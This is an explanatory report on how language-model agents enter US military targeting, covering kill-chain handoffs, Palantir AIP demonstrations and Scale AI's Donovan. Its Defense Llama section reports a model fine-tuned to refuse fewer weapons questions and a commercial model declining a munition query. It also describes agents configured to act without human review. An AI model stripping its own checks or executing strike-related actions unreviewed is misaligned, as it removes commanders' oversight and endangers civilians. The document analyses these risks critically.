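# Language-model agents in military targeting software

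## What are the steps of a strike, and what is a language-model agent?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, matching a weapon or other means to it, and checking the result. Since 2023, defense companies and armed forces have connected large language models (LLMs) to the software that staffs use for this work. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text and produces text, code or commands in response to instructions. The best-known products are Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), Scale AI's Donovan and Anduril's Lattice, all from American companies. The Pentagon also runs two projects, Thunderforge and Agent Network, that bring LLMs into planning and command. US forces used the Pentagon's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, in the war in Iran in 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for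 Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Armed forces call the sequence of steps in a strike the kill chain and usually list them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Software may do one step and leave the next unchanged, so we can only say how much of targeting language models have taken over if we specify which steps we mean. A handoff is a point in the sequence where a person must read, judge, approve or pass on something before the next step begins.

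The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out how US forces divide this work. It is eight years old, but newer texts are hard to obtain. A chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) shows that readers need a military access card to open current joint publications online. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the more detailed manual for fast-moving cases, has restricted distribution. The outline has probably not changed, since the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), from August, still includes the same six-phase targeting cycle and six-step kill chain. Details such as who holds which authority in a given theater may well have changed.

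### A suspected launcher, from first image to damage report

In an invented example, a surveillance drone flies over a farm outside a village at dawn and records a long truck under a net, with what might be launch tubes on the bed. Rockets came from the same valley earlier that week. If the truck is a launcher, it may fire and leave within half an hour.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into deliberate targeting, for targets that staffs know about in advance and schedule, and dynamic targeting, mostly for targets that turn up during the current operating period, usually 24 hours. The truck calls for dynamic targeting. Staffs have less time for such a target, and may often describe it in less detail than a planned one before they strike it.

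In the find step, an analyst looks at the drone video alongside other intelligence, such as an intercepted radio call or a report of last night's rocket fire. At this stage the truck is only an "emerging target". The analyst can send it on for quick action, pass it to the slower deliberate process, keep looking, or drop it if the tubes turn out to be irrigation pipe.

To fix the target, the staff turn another sensor on the farm. They need a positive identification from features they can observe, a location precise enough for the weapon, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay. Tracking starts once they have that fix and lasts until they know the strike's effect. If the truck drives into a wood and the drone loses it, they have to fix it again, and may have to find it again first.

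Most of the judgment happens in the step that the military confusingly calls "target". Someone nominates the truck. Operations staff then validate it by checking that hitting it serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when and how troops may use force. They also check the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Suppose a school on the list is 300 meters east of the farm. The truck itself is not on the list, so it can remain a valid target, but the school affects every later choice. A valid target can also have its own restrictions, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

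The staff next work out options. An artillery battery could fire at once, an armed drone could arrive in twelve minutes with a smaller warhead, or the strike could wait until the truck leaves the village. Specialists called weaponeers calculate the type and quantity of weapons needed for the effect the commander wants. Trained and certified personnel estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property, and a military lawyer reviews the case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid settling the decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", so a low casualty estimate isn't enough to authorize a strike. If the expected harm exceeds the theater's limits for sensitive targets, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

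If the commander approves the armed drone, the order has to reach the crew, and the crew has to understand it. The crew keeps checking the target's identification throughout the engagement, because a school bus may have pulled up in the meantime. The first assessment after impact covers whether the weapon hit and what the damage looks like. Staffs generally don't recommend a second attack based on that assessment alone, although a confirmed miss can be enough. A fuller assessment then covers the damage, how the munition performed, and any harm to civilians.

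The Joint Chiefs' process can reasonably be divided into eleven handoffs, one wherever a person has to act before the next step can begin. The Joint Chiefs do not count handoffs themselves, and a finer division would give more. In the table, J-2 is the intelligence section of a joint staff, J-3 is operations and J-5 is plans. A component is the land, air or sea part of the force.

| No. | Handoff | Kill-chain step | Who does it in US practice, following the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
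|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading incoming intelligence | Find | J-2 analysts, with help from national intelligence agencies |
| 2 | Confirming a detection | Find, fix | Intelligence analysts, or the aircrew that made the detection |
| 3 | Tasking a sensor for another look | Fix, track | J-2 sets the priorities; the components supply most of the sensors |
| 4 | Nominating the target | Target | Components, J-2 or J-3 |
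| 5 | Validating it against law, rules of engagement and no-strike lists | Target | Operations staff in fast cases, a validation board for planned targets; J-2 maintains the no-strike list |
| 6 | Drafting and comparing courses of action | Target | J-5 for larger plans; operations and component staff for a single target |
| 7 | Choosing the strike asset | Target | Component planners, with targeting specialists and weaponeers |
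| 8 | Estimating civilian harm and reviewing legality | Target | Certified estimators; the staff judge advocate, who is the commander's lawyer |
| 9 | Approving the strike | Target | The commander or a delegate; the Secretary of Defense or the President for sensitive targets |
| 10 | Sending the order | Engage | The component that carries out the strike |
| 11 | Assessing the result | Assess | Component units report; J-2 assesses the damage and J-3 the munition |

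The course of action (COA) in handoff 6 is one worked-out option for achieving a military objective. A strike asset is the aircraft, artillery unit, missile or drone that a staff proposes for the attack.

Only handoff 9 is formally the decision to use force. But the officer who takes it has usually not watched the drone video or searched the no-strike list. That officer judges a picture that eight earlier handoffs have put together, so software that changes handoff 1 or 2 can change the outcome at 9 without touching the approval at all. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, matters for the same reason.)

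The chain also involves a lot of clerical work. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the Maven Smart System. He recalled that staffs used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. The figure is a recollection rather than a measurement, and Cukor has a stake in the program, but it helps explain why the early handoffs attract software companies.

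The eleven steps do not always run in order or involve eleven people, and staffs may do several at once. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go through nearly the whole chain by itself, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process" in such cases. For the most urgent targets, they recommend that commanders make as many decisions as possible in advance and give authority to whichever command post has the best information. Short chains therefore existed before language models, so when a company claims that its product has cut the time for a strike, the comparison depends heavily on whether the old method was a full headquarters staff or one aircrew with standing permission.

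### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text, and often images, and returns text. It has no connection to the drone over the farm. To make an agent, programmers put the model inside a program that can act on its output.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in code, from agents, in which the model directs the process and selects tools as it goes. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about LLMs, recorded a shorter definition at an Anthropic workshop: "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Customers use "agent" for both designs, as Anthropic also points out, so a product with "agent" in its name may be a fixed script that uses a language model at one or two points.

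In the invented case, the loop might begin when an analyst types an instruction to find out whether the truck at the farm is still there and whether it has fired before. The program sends the model this instruction and a list of tools that gives each tool's name, what it does and what information it needs. The list might include one tool for requesting an image, one for searching old reports and one for looking up which sensors are free.

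The model then returns a tool call. Temporal's *Basic agentic loop with Claude and tool calling*, a tutorial from a software company, shows how little this involves: the model outputs the name of a tool and the values to fill in, and the surrounding program runs the tool. A request for an image could look like this:

```
{
  "tool": "request_image",
  "location": "farm track, grid square A7",
  "sensor": "nearest available drone",
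  "needed_by": "06:40",
  "reason": "check whether suspected launcher is still present"
}
```

Nothing happens to any drone until the program checks the request and passes it to the system that controls the sensors. The program then sends the results back to the model, for instance an image from 06:34 and a note that one vehicle is visible. The model now has the instruction, its earlier call and the new data. It may return a second call, such as a search of a week of reports for rocket fire within five kilometers, and the program runs that search and adds the results. The loop continues until the model returns an answer instead of another call. AI Hero's *Building Effective Agents*, in its summary of Anthropic's guidance, includes two other reasons the loop can stop: it reaches a limit the programmers set on the number of rounds, or the agent hands the question back to a person. Larger systems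 add orchestration, in which software divides a task among several models, tools and people and passes results between them.

In targeting software, what an agent can do depends on its tools and on the program that runs its calls. PromptLayer's *How to Build an Anthropic Agent Loop*, a vendor guide, makes the application around the model responsible for checking and executing each call. If the model has no tool that sends strike orders, and cannot send them indirectly through another tool, no crew will receive an order it writes.

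Mistakes also carry forward, because each result is used in the next call. If the first image description wrongly mentions launch tubes, the search for earlier rocket fire starts from that error and may well find something that seems to fit. PromptLayer also warns that a badly built loop can let the model make up data that should have come from a tool, which at the farm would mean a convincing description of an image that no sensor took.

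### Four kinds of software

News reports often write "AI" for four different things that can all sit behind the same screen.

Computer vision finds and labels objects in pictures. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System puts a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video. Computer vision models are often trained on specialized images for a specific task. Ranking algorithms match assets to targets and order the candidates by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. This takes data and arithmetic, and doesn't require a language model. Language models can summarize forty reports, answer a question about them in ordinary English, or write up three courses of action for a planner to compare.

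An agent can call all of these. It might query the vision system for every truck labeled in the valley since midnight, send one truck's location to the ranking algorithm, and have a language model write up the result. CSIS describes a similar Palantir example from March 2026, in which the software loaded detections from drone sensors into an AIP agent and the agent recommended possible next steps.

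The distinction matters most when a strike goes wrong. Suppose the strike at the farm destroys a load of irrigation pipe. The vision model may have mislabeled the truck, or the language model may have dropped the word "possible" from its summary of a cautious label. The agent may also have fetched accurate information but never called the tool that would have fetched a second image. If the truck was in fact carrying rockets but the warhead was far too large for a site near a school, the ranking algorithm may have sorted by speed alone. Each of these faults needs a different test, and a good score for the vision model is no evidence about the other three.

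### Drafting, queueing and executing

The engineer Chip Huyen divides an agent's tools into read-only actions, which gather information, and write actions, which change something (as described in Willison, 2025). Searching old reports is read-only, while moving a drone is a write action.

For targeting, write actions need to be divided further. An agent can draft an action, producing a proposed order that has no effect until somebody acts on it. It can queue the action, which places the completed order in the approving officer's list to await approval. Or it can execute the action, which sends the order without further human action. The wording of the order may be identical in all three cases.

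These differences correspond fairly well to two phrases from the debate over autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, which corresponds to queueing. With a human on the loop, a person supervises, and the system executes unless someone stops it. The distinction is less clear than the phrases suggest. If the software lets an officer release thirty queued requests with one click, or approves a request automatically when nobody objects within a minute, the screen may say "queued for approval" even though nobody has to review each request.

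The consequences of an agent executing its own request also depend on the handoff. At handoff 3, the agent moves a camera, and the likely harm is that another unit loses its drone for ten minutes. At handoff 10, it sends a crew the order to fire.

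## What did Palantir's 2023 demonstration show?

Palantir released a promotional video for its Artificial Intelligence Platform on April 25, 2023, according to Straight Arrow News' *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*. In the video, titled "AIP for Defense", a military operator monitoring Eastern Europe works through a chat window, from the first alert about enemy equipment to the order sending an infantry team against a tank. The scenario was hypothetical, and CSIS describes the capabilities in it as planned ones. The video is good evidence of what Palantir wanted to build, but not of how well a language model would do the work.

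### From the alert to the order

Several outlets described the video in detail. AI News (2023) listed the operator's typed requests, and Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* quoted much of the narration. *Battlefield Chat*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covered the commander's part, and *Palantir just showed off an AI that can go to war*, from the newsletter TheTechOasis, followed the sequence to the final order. These accounts mostly describe what appeared on the screen. The division of labor behind it is partly inferred, and the table marks those inferences with "probably."

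| Action | What the person did | What the language model did | What other software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Received it | Probably nothing | Reported military equipment in a field 30 km from friendly forces |
| First look | Typed "Show me more details" | Probably interpreted the request | Displayed satellite images, in which an object-detection model located a tank |
| Enemy unit | Asked which enemy units were in the region | Probably suggested the likely formation | Probably supplied the intelligence records |
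| New images | Asked for images with a resolution of one meter or better | Probably turned the sentence into a sensor request | Sent an MQ-9 Reaper drone, which streamed video |
| Identification | Found or confirmed a T-80, a Soviet-era tank, in the drone's images | Probably nothing | Displayed the images |
| Courses of action | Asked for three | Proposed an F-16 fighter jet, long-range artillery, or a team with Javelin antitank missiles | Probably supplied the positions of friendly forces |
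| Chain of command | Told AIP to send the options up | Probably passed on the request | Delivered the options to the commander |
| Choice | The commander chose the ground team | Probably nothing | Probably logged the decision |
| Route and supplies | Asked about the terrain for a Stryker armored vehicle and a platoon, and how many Javelins "Team Omega" had | Drafted the plan and worded the answers | Probably calculated the route and looked up the stock |
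| Jamming | Asked for jammers against enemy communications, which the commander ordered | Probably passed the request to a planning tool | Probably matched jammers to targets |
| Final order | Asked for a summary of the plan, then gave the order to start | Wrote the summary | Probably sent the order to the team |

The operator mostly typed rather than clicked, and entered a new request at nearly every stage. In the previous section's terms, this was a language model with tools, but the operator decided what came next.

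The accounts disagree about how the tank was found. In *Battlefield Chat*, the object-detection model locates it in a satellite image and the drone video then confirms it. In Vice's account, the operator discovers the T-80 only after the Reaper has taken its pictures. This affects how much the operator contributed, because confirming a label already on the screen is easier to do carelessly than identifying a vehicle without one. In *Battlefield Chat*, the alert also places the enemy already in friendly territory, whereas AI News and Vice describe equipment gathering near friendly forces. The two situations could call for different responses under the rules of engagement.

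The question about the enemy unit probably left the most judgment to a model. A few vehicles in a field may belong to a small patrol or to the front of a battalion, and the narration called the answer a "likely unit formation". If that guess is wrong, every later step is based on the wrong enemy, and a commander might send one Javelin team against thirty tanks.

When requesting the drone, the operator specified how sharp the images should be but, in AI News' version of the request, did not name an aircraft. Software then selected and launched the Reaper. None of the accounts describe a second approval, so one typed sentence seems to have been enough to complete handoff 3, tasking a sensor, and move a real aircraft (or what would have been a real one). Staffs usually have more requests for drones than drones, and the video apparently didn't address who would lose the use of this one.

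The operator's wording also limited the commander's choice. The operator asked the model to "Generate three courses of action to target this enemy equipment", and all three answers were ways of attacking it. None suggested watching the field for another hour. The commander saw only these three options, not the request that produced them.

The published accounts leave out several of the eleven handoffs. They mention no check of the tank against a no-strike list, no estimate of civilian harm, no lawyer and no assessment after the attack. The request for jammers referred to "validated" communications targets, so in the scenario, somebody had already validated those. The video made the chain look shorter than it is in US practice, and the missing parts include some of the slowest and most contested. However, a short promotional film has to leave things out, and a tank in a field is an easier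 case than a covered truck beside a village.

### The ontology and the tools

A language model has no information of its own about Team Omega's missiles. In Palantir's software, that information comes from what the company calls the ontology, a structured model of an organization and the things it deals with. Palantir's *Ontology building* describes objects, their properties, and the links between them. In an invented example, Team Omega could be an object whose properties include its position and number of missiles. One link could connect the team to its vehicle, and another the tank to the drone image in which it appears. Palantir's *The Ontology system* describes a military use in which an ontology connects information on the readiness of deployed forces to the processes behind reconnaissance and target selection.

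According to *Tools*, part of Palantir's current documentation, a customer can let an agent search these objects with an object query tool and specify which types it may search. The system in the 2023 video may have been simpler. An agent with this tool can look up the answer to the question about Javelins in a database, so the model only has to put the number into a sentence, which is far more reliable than letting it guess. But if the team fired two missiles an hour ago and nobody updated the record, the agent will report a number that is too high and link to a record that appears to support it.

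Other tools let the agent run a function, such as a route calculation, or operate another Palantir application, for instance by moving a map to a given place. The agent can also have a tool that lets it stop and ask the user for clarification, which would be useful when someone requests images of "this location" while two locations are on the screen.

An action tool lets the agent change something. The customer can configure it to run automatically or only after the user confirms. In the manual setting, the agent fills in the fields and the user confirms them, according to a reply to AryanThadani02's question *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?* on the company's forum. This resembles the distinction between queueing and executing in the previous section, except that the person who confirms may be the one who made the request. The customer has to build in approval by a separate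 officer.

What happens after the confirmation depends on how the customer has set up the action. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* explains that an action may change only a record inside the ontology or also write to one or more outside systems. Marking a tank as an approved target could therefore change only a line in a database or also send the coordinates to an artillery unit's software, and the button might look the same in both cases.

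The same documentation gives the example of Onyx Incorporated, a fictional medical equipment maker that has lost a supplier of raw material for surgical masks. An agent called Disruption Bot searches the company's records and models and proposes a new allocation of materials. The software stages the proposal as a scenario, a separate copy in which staff can examine the consequences before anything changes in the factories. By default, an analyst then reviews the proposal. Onyx can also let trusted agents complete some actions without human review, and can later expand or restrict that permission. An armed force would presumably set stricter limits than a medical equipment maker, but the example shows that the customer controls whether human review is required, at least for the actions Palantir describes.

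An agent's permissions determine what it can read and do. Palantir applies the same policies to agents and people and checks them at each interaction, down to single rows and columns of data. An agent takes its permissions either from a human user or from a defined project. If an operator has no clearance for intercepted radio calls, an agent working under that operator's permissions should not be able to read them either. This protects secrets, but two officers with different permissions could ask which enemy units are in the region and get different answers, and the answers might not show what information the model lacked.

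For each decision, the platform also logs when someone made it, through which application, and on which version of the data. AI News reported in 2023 that every answer in AIP kept links to the records behind it. After a bad strike, such a log could help investigators find out whether the fault lay in an image label, an outdated record or the model's summary. During the operation, an officer can check the number of Javelins by opening the record. Checking "this is probably a battalion" is harder because there is no equivalent record, so the officer would have to review the evidence from which the model inferred it and redo much of the analyst's work.

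### The reaction in 2023

Critics focused on how little the human seemed to do. Vice saw hardly any role for the operator beyond asking the chatbot for suggestions and approving them. Engadget's *Palantir shows off an AI that can go to war* described the operator as mostly agreeing with the chatbot. Both outlets pointed out that the video did not explain how AIP would deal with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up.

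Palantir addressed such concerns in the video itself. The narrator said that LLMs "must be controlled in this highly regulated and sensitive context", and about half of the video covered the controls rather than the battle. According to Palantir, customers could decide what each model could see and do, guardrails would prevent unauthorized actions, and the secure record of operations would reduce legal and ethical risks. The narrator also said that using the system well requires a deep understanding of "military doctrine, logistics and battle dynamics", according to time-stamped quotations in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on moral responsibility whose text also covers the 2023 video.

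These controls address a different problem from the one the critics raised. A permission can stop a model from launching a drone without authority, and a log can show who approved the launch, but neither corrects a false statement about an enemy unit or helps an officer notice it. *Bad, mad, and cooked* makes this objection more carefully than the press did, arguing that the video and its documentation gave operators no transparent guidance on how to verify the LLM's output. The links to source records partly answer this objection by giving a suspicious operator somewhere to start checking.

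Vice's description of the human role is a little unfair to the scenario. The operator looked at the drone's images, and a different person, the commander, chose among the options. Vice also makes approval sound like a formality, although it is the one step that US doctrine reserves for the commander. The criticism is strongest for the three courses of action. According to the narration, the operator used AIP to "automatically send these options up the chain of command", and no account describes the operator correcting or rejecting any of them first. If a staff worked this way, the commander would be the first person to judge the model's plans, with less time and less detail than the operator had.

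### What had changed by 2026

A settings page in the 2023 demonstration showed three small models. Vice identified them as Google's FLAN-T5 XL (about 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training), a fine-tuned version of GPT-NeoX-20B from the research group EleutherAI (about 20 billion), and Dolly-v2-12b from the software company Databricks (about 12 billion). *Battlefield Chat* objected that chatbots already invented facts and failed at basic math, and that small models like these were especially prone to such errors. It isn't certain that any of the three produced the answers in the chat window, since Palantir also offered to connect larger models such as GPT-4.

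By November 2025, the menu of models was very different. *Integrated AI* (Thompson, 2026) lists the options in a screenshot from a NATO event, which Palantir published the following March. They included OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and two versions of Meta's Llama 4, with 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. The larger Llama has twenty times as many parameters as the biggest model on the 2023 list and more than 130 times as many as the smallest. Both Llama models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, so the difference in computation is smaller than these ratios. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size, and Thompson's estimate of several trillion parameters is a guess.

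In March 2026, WIRED described several Palantir demonstrations, and NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* reported on its findings. One demonstration closely resembles the 2023 scenario. An alert leads to a question about the enemy unit, the chatbot suggests an armored battalion, and a drone collects more images. The chatbot then offers an airstrike, artillery or a ground team, a commander chooses, and the software prepares routes and jamming. This is so similar that it may well be the old video, so it is weak evidence that the workflow had developed. Other demonstrations went further, showing analysts asking the chatbot to interpret satellite images and draw strategies on digital maps. In a 2025 demonstration, Claude, which Palantir had added to AIP in November 2024, wrote an intelligence report on Operation Spider's Web, a Ukrainian drone strike.

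The NATO event shows the change more clearly because outside companies connected their own products to an unclassified copy of the Maven Smart System. The work took about three weeks, according to Thompson, who relies on Palantir's account. In one example, Safran.AI, a French company, supplied data on 12,000 objects that its vision software had detected in satellite images. A user typed a request for a particular type of Russian aircraft, and an AIP agent returned two matches within seconds. The example is a convincing demonstration of search, but it doesn't measure how many aircraft the vision software had missed or mislabeled, and the agent could not have found those by searching the labels.

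In the 2023 video the chat window appeared to plan the flight, but the German drone maker Quantum Systems used its own ordinary planning software for that step. The operator marked an area, the types of object to look for and the urgency, and the software produced the flight plan. This is probably a sensible choice when the task is to route an aircraft around hills and trees. In Thompson's description, the AIP agent was used only after the flight, when the operator selected some of the detections and asked it to analyze them against reference documents on how Russian forces organize.

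Courses of action also became more elaborate. Hadean, a British company, used language models to draft options from the positions of forces, their equipment, the objectives and NATO doctrine, then simulated each option and compared the results. It used different models for different parts of the job. A commander would see simulation results, not just three suggestions in a chat window. But the comparison depends on the simulation, and a plan can score well because the simulated enemy behaves in a way that favors it.

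Thompson is right that the models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, but goes a little too far in concluding that the software around them barely changed. Palantir's *Pro-code agents* describes agents that programmers write with development kits from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and that can read and write a customer's data. Such an agent can carry out a series of steps from one instruction, whereas in 2023 the operator typed each request.

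Customers can partly decide how much of the remaining human work to keep. After interviews with Palantir in May 2026, Janes, a defense intelligence publisher, reported that parts of the platform could run automatically to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defense work in the UK, told Janes that a human remains in the loop, but also described the system as "adaptable to the requirement of the military". Connecting a sensor to a weapon this way doesn't require a language model, so ordinary automation, as well as better agents, could remove the human steps in the 2023 video.

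## How did Scale AI's Donovan put language models on classified networks?

The companies at the NATO event could choose among recent models partly because they used an unclassified copy of Maven. Real reports on enemy units are kept on classified networks, where far fewer models are available, as CSIS points out. Scale AI, a San Francisco company that labels data for training AI, announced Donovan, an assistant for such a network, in May 2023. Anthropic's Claude followed in November 2024 as part of Palantir's software.

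### Why a secret network needs its own copy of the model

A consumer chatbot sends each question over the internet to a commercial data center. On a classified network, the same arrangement would send secrets out with every question. Some companies offered a chat window on a government cloud that passed questions to a commercial model outside. According to Breaking Defense's *How to tame your chatbot* (2024), the Pentagon did not allow this and preferred to run the model on an isolated network.

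The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the security rules for clouds that hold Pentagon data and sorts those clouds into impact levels. Level 2 is for mostly public information, level 4 for sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 for information up to secret. A level 6 cloud runs in a facility approved for classified work, physically separate from ordinary customers' servers, and connects only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret network. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* lists these conditions, along with citizenship restrictions on the provider's staff.

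Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a cloud service needs two approvals before a military system can use it. DISA first assesses the service and gives it a provisional authorization. The official responsible for the system then decides whether to accept the risk of using the service for the system's data. The authorization covers only that service, and an application running on it still needs its own assessment. A model developer therefore can't reach secret data just by renting servers from a company with an approved service. Both approvals concern security, so passing them doesn't show that a model's output is accurate.

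People on the same network are not all allowed to read the same things. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon’s most*, gives an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a data company. An Iraq analyst should not read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. But if an agency trained one model on all its reports, the analyst might get that information by asking the model the right question.

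The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which keeps the reports in a database outside the model. For each question, software searches only the part of the database that the user is allowed to see, then gives the model the relevant passages for that answer. The model therefore doesn't need to be trained on the reports. Secure systems often delete the questions and answers when the session ends.

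Computing capacity is also limited. According to Precision Federal's contractor's guide *On-prem LLM deployment for air-gapped federal environments* (2026), a disconnected network has no automatic updates or extra cloud capacity, so its operators must work for months with the model and hardware they chose. In a common format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 26 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone, and one with 70 billion needs about 140. A model that stays in service for months also lacks information about recent events, which is another reason to supply recent reports through retrieval.

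### Donovan's launch and its tools

Scale announced Donovan on May 10, 2023. According to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*, the company was deploying the first LLM "on a classified network for the XVIII Airborne Corps", an Army headquarters that also used Maven in its exercises. This could mean the first on any classified network, or only the first for the corps. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, said in a statement to the Senate that Donovan was the first LLM on any US government classified network. Both claims come from Scale, and the broader one is unconfirmed because an intelligence agency could have run an earlier trial without announcing it.

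In an early demonstration that Thompson describes, an operator asked Donovan to show ships behaving unusually in the Taiwan Strait and to generate courses of action. Donovan offered three, including a flyby by a P-3 Orion patrol aircraft and the use of an underwater asset. At least one of these was probably a way to get a closer look, whereas all three options in Palantir's video were attacks.

*Celebrating one year of Scale Donovan* describes the features Scale AI had added by the product's first anniversary. Users could select an area on a map and ask about it, and Donovan would pin to the map any sources for its answer that named a location. It could also turn an ordinary sentence into a request to another database or application and put the result into words. Staff who answered the same questions every day could save them as a report template. Scale claims that users cut work from hours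 to minutes, but doesn't describe a test.

Donovan's choice of models also grew. An older version of Scale AI's product page named one model supplier, the Canadian company Cohere. The company's *Donovan Changelog* later mentions Claude 4, Mistral, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova. But each installation can have its own list of models, so a user on a secret network may not have been able to select Claude 4.

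With the newer Agent Factory, staff can build an agent without programming by writing its instructions, choosing a model, attaching documents and connecting tools. Scale AI's current product page, *Donovan*, also advertises a library of finished agents, including one that extracts addresses from intelligence reports and one that analyzes artillery capabilities. Scale calls them "Super Intelligence" agents. However, the example on the page is a workflow rather than an agent by Anthropic's distinction, because the software follows a fixed sequence in which it fetches news data, searches it, filters the results and passes them to Llama 3.3.

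Donovan has level 4 approval, which covers unclassified work. Scale describes it as "field-ready" on classified networks but doesn't name an authorization for them. An older page listed the secret network while the level 4 approval was still in progress, so a military customer probably approved the classified installation separately.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a planner at a corps headquarters wants to know where an enemy artillery brigade has gone since Monday, and then options for dealing with it. Scale AI's *Donovan Quickstart Guide* and its older guide for programmers, *Run citation driven chat*, explain the steps. The brigade and the reports in this example are invented.

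A user first has to upload the 200 reports and the corps's own orders, and give each file a classification label. The user can label many files at once, which makes it easy to mislabel one. Donovan then splits the files into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a file misses this step, the search can't find it.

The planner selects up to ten collections to search and types the question. Software converts the question into numbers too and retrieves the passages whose numbers are most similar. The search can go wrong before the language model writes anything, because a passage similar in meaning to the question may not be relevant. A report from last year that names the brigade may match the question better than yesterday's report of "eight guns at the quarry", the one the planner needs.

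Next, the model receives the question and the retrieved passages and drafts an answer. It might write that two batteries moved to the quarry on Tuesday, with a citation linked to the source passage. The citation is the planner's best chance to check the model's work. If the passage reads "possibly two batteries", the planner can see that the model left out "possibly". But the citation can't reveal a report that the search missed. To find one, the planner would have to search again in different words or ask the intelligence section.

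Donovan also works when the user selects no documents. The model then answers only from its training, and the missing citations might be the only difference a hurried planner notices.

The planner now asks for three courses of action that fit the corps's orders. Donovan retrieves passages on the commander's objectives and on friendly units, and the model proposes an artillery strike, an air strike, or waiting until the rest of the brigade arrives. The planner can check the position of a friendly launcher against a source. But there may be no source for the claim that the enemy will stay until dawn or for the model's ranking of the options, so the planner may have to judge these without citations.

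If the planner finds a mistake, correcting it in the same conversation may not be enough, because Donovan keeps the earlier messages as context. Scale recommends starting a new conversation to clear that context or get better answers.

At the end, the planner has a summary and three drafts. Donovan has done much of the reading in handoff 1 and written the first draft for handoff 6. Other people still have to confirm the guns, nominate and validate the target, estimate civilian harm and approve a strike.

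### Defense Llama and the testing of models

Commercial models often refuse questions about weapons, which frustrates military planners. Dan Tadross of Scale said that models refused some questions even on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). He said an officer who gets the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" during an exercise will "slam the laptop closed".

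Scale spent about a year adapting Meta's Llama 3 to reduce these refusals, and presented the result, Defense Llama, in November 2024. The company trained it on military doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy. It then used examples of preferred answers that followed the intelligence community's style guides to make the model's tone more formal. That tone may make a weak answer look like a finished intelligence assessment.

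Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama in Donovan alongside a commercial model. He asked which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. The commercial model apologized and declined to answer. Defense Llama gave a long answer about the hardness of the target, the distance to civilian facilities, the surroundings and the time available.

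This demonstration came close to handoffs 7 and 8, choosing the means of attack and estimating civilian harm. But a weaponeer already knows that distance and hardness matter, and needs a calculation for a particular warhead and building. The comparison mainly measured how readily the models answered, which is what Scale had trained Defense Llama for. DefenseScoop reports no check of whether the answer was right. A model that refuses less often is also more likely to answer a question that omits something vital, such as whether the civilian facility is a warehouse or a hospital.

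In 2024 Scale also partnered with the Pentagon to evaluate AI systems, and Wang said that his team was helping to build benchmark tests for LLMs, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Pentagon needs such tests because DISA's approvals don't measure accuracy, but it is awkward that Scale was helping to write the tests while selling LLM software to the same customer. No independent test of Donovan or Defense Llama seems to be public. Scale's product page shows a factual accuracy of 0.91 and a hallucination rate of 0.14 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but these figures appear in an illustration of the comparison screen, with no information about the questions or the scoring.

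### Contracts, spending and users

The largest figures in Scale's contract announcements are the most that the Pentagon can order. In September 2025, Scale signed a five-year agreement worth up to $100 million with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It followed two and a half years of prototype agreements, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI partners with CDAO*. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) gives the first commitment as $40.7 million for preparing data for use with AI, so this large order was not for Donovan. In August 2025, the Army had given Scale a research contract worth $99.5 million, and Jamison (2025) reports that the contracting office would set the funding with each order.

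In May 2026, the CDAO raised the ceiling of its agreement to $500 million. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) quotes Tadross as saying that the Pentagon was "pushing the limits" of the original contract, which suggests that orders had come close to $100 million in less than eight months. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) gives no total for spending and no separate figure for Donovan. Scale's announcement names the Army, Navy and Marine Corps among the customers, but the agreement also covers labeled images, computer vision and engineering work, so they may not all be using Donovan.

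Public evidence of Donovan's role in targeting comes mostly from demonstrations and Scale's descriptions. Tadross told DefenseScoop in 2024 that some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, had access to Defense Llama, but he declined to name the units or networks. The artillery agent in Scale's library suggests an interest in targeting work, though it could equally be used for training or writing reports. No public account seems to connect Donovan to a particular strike.

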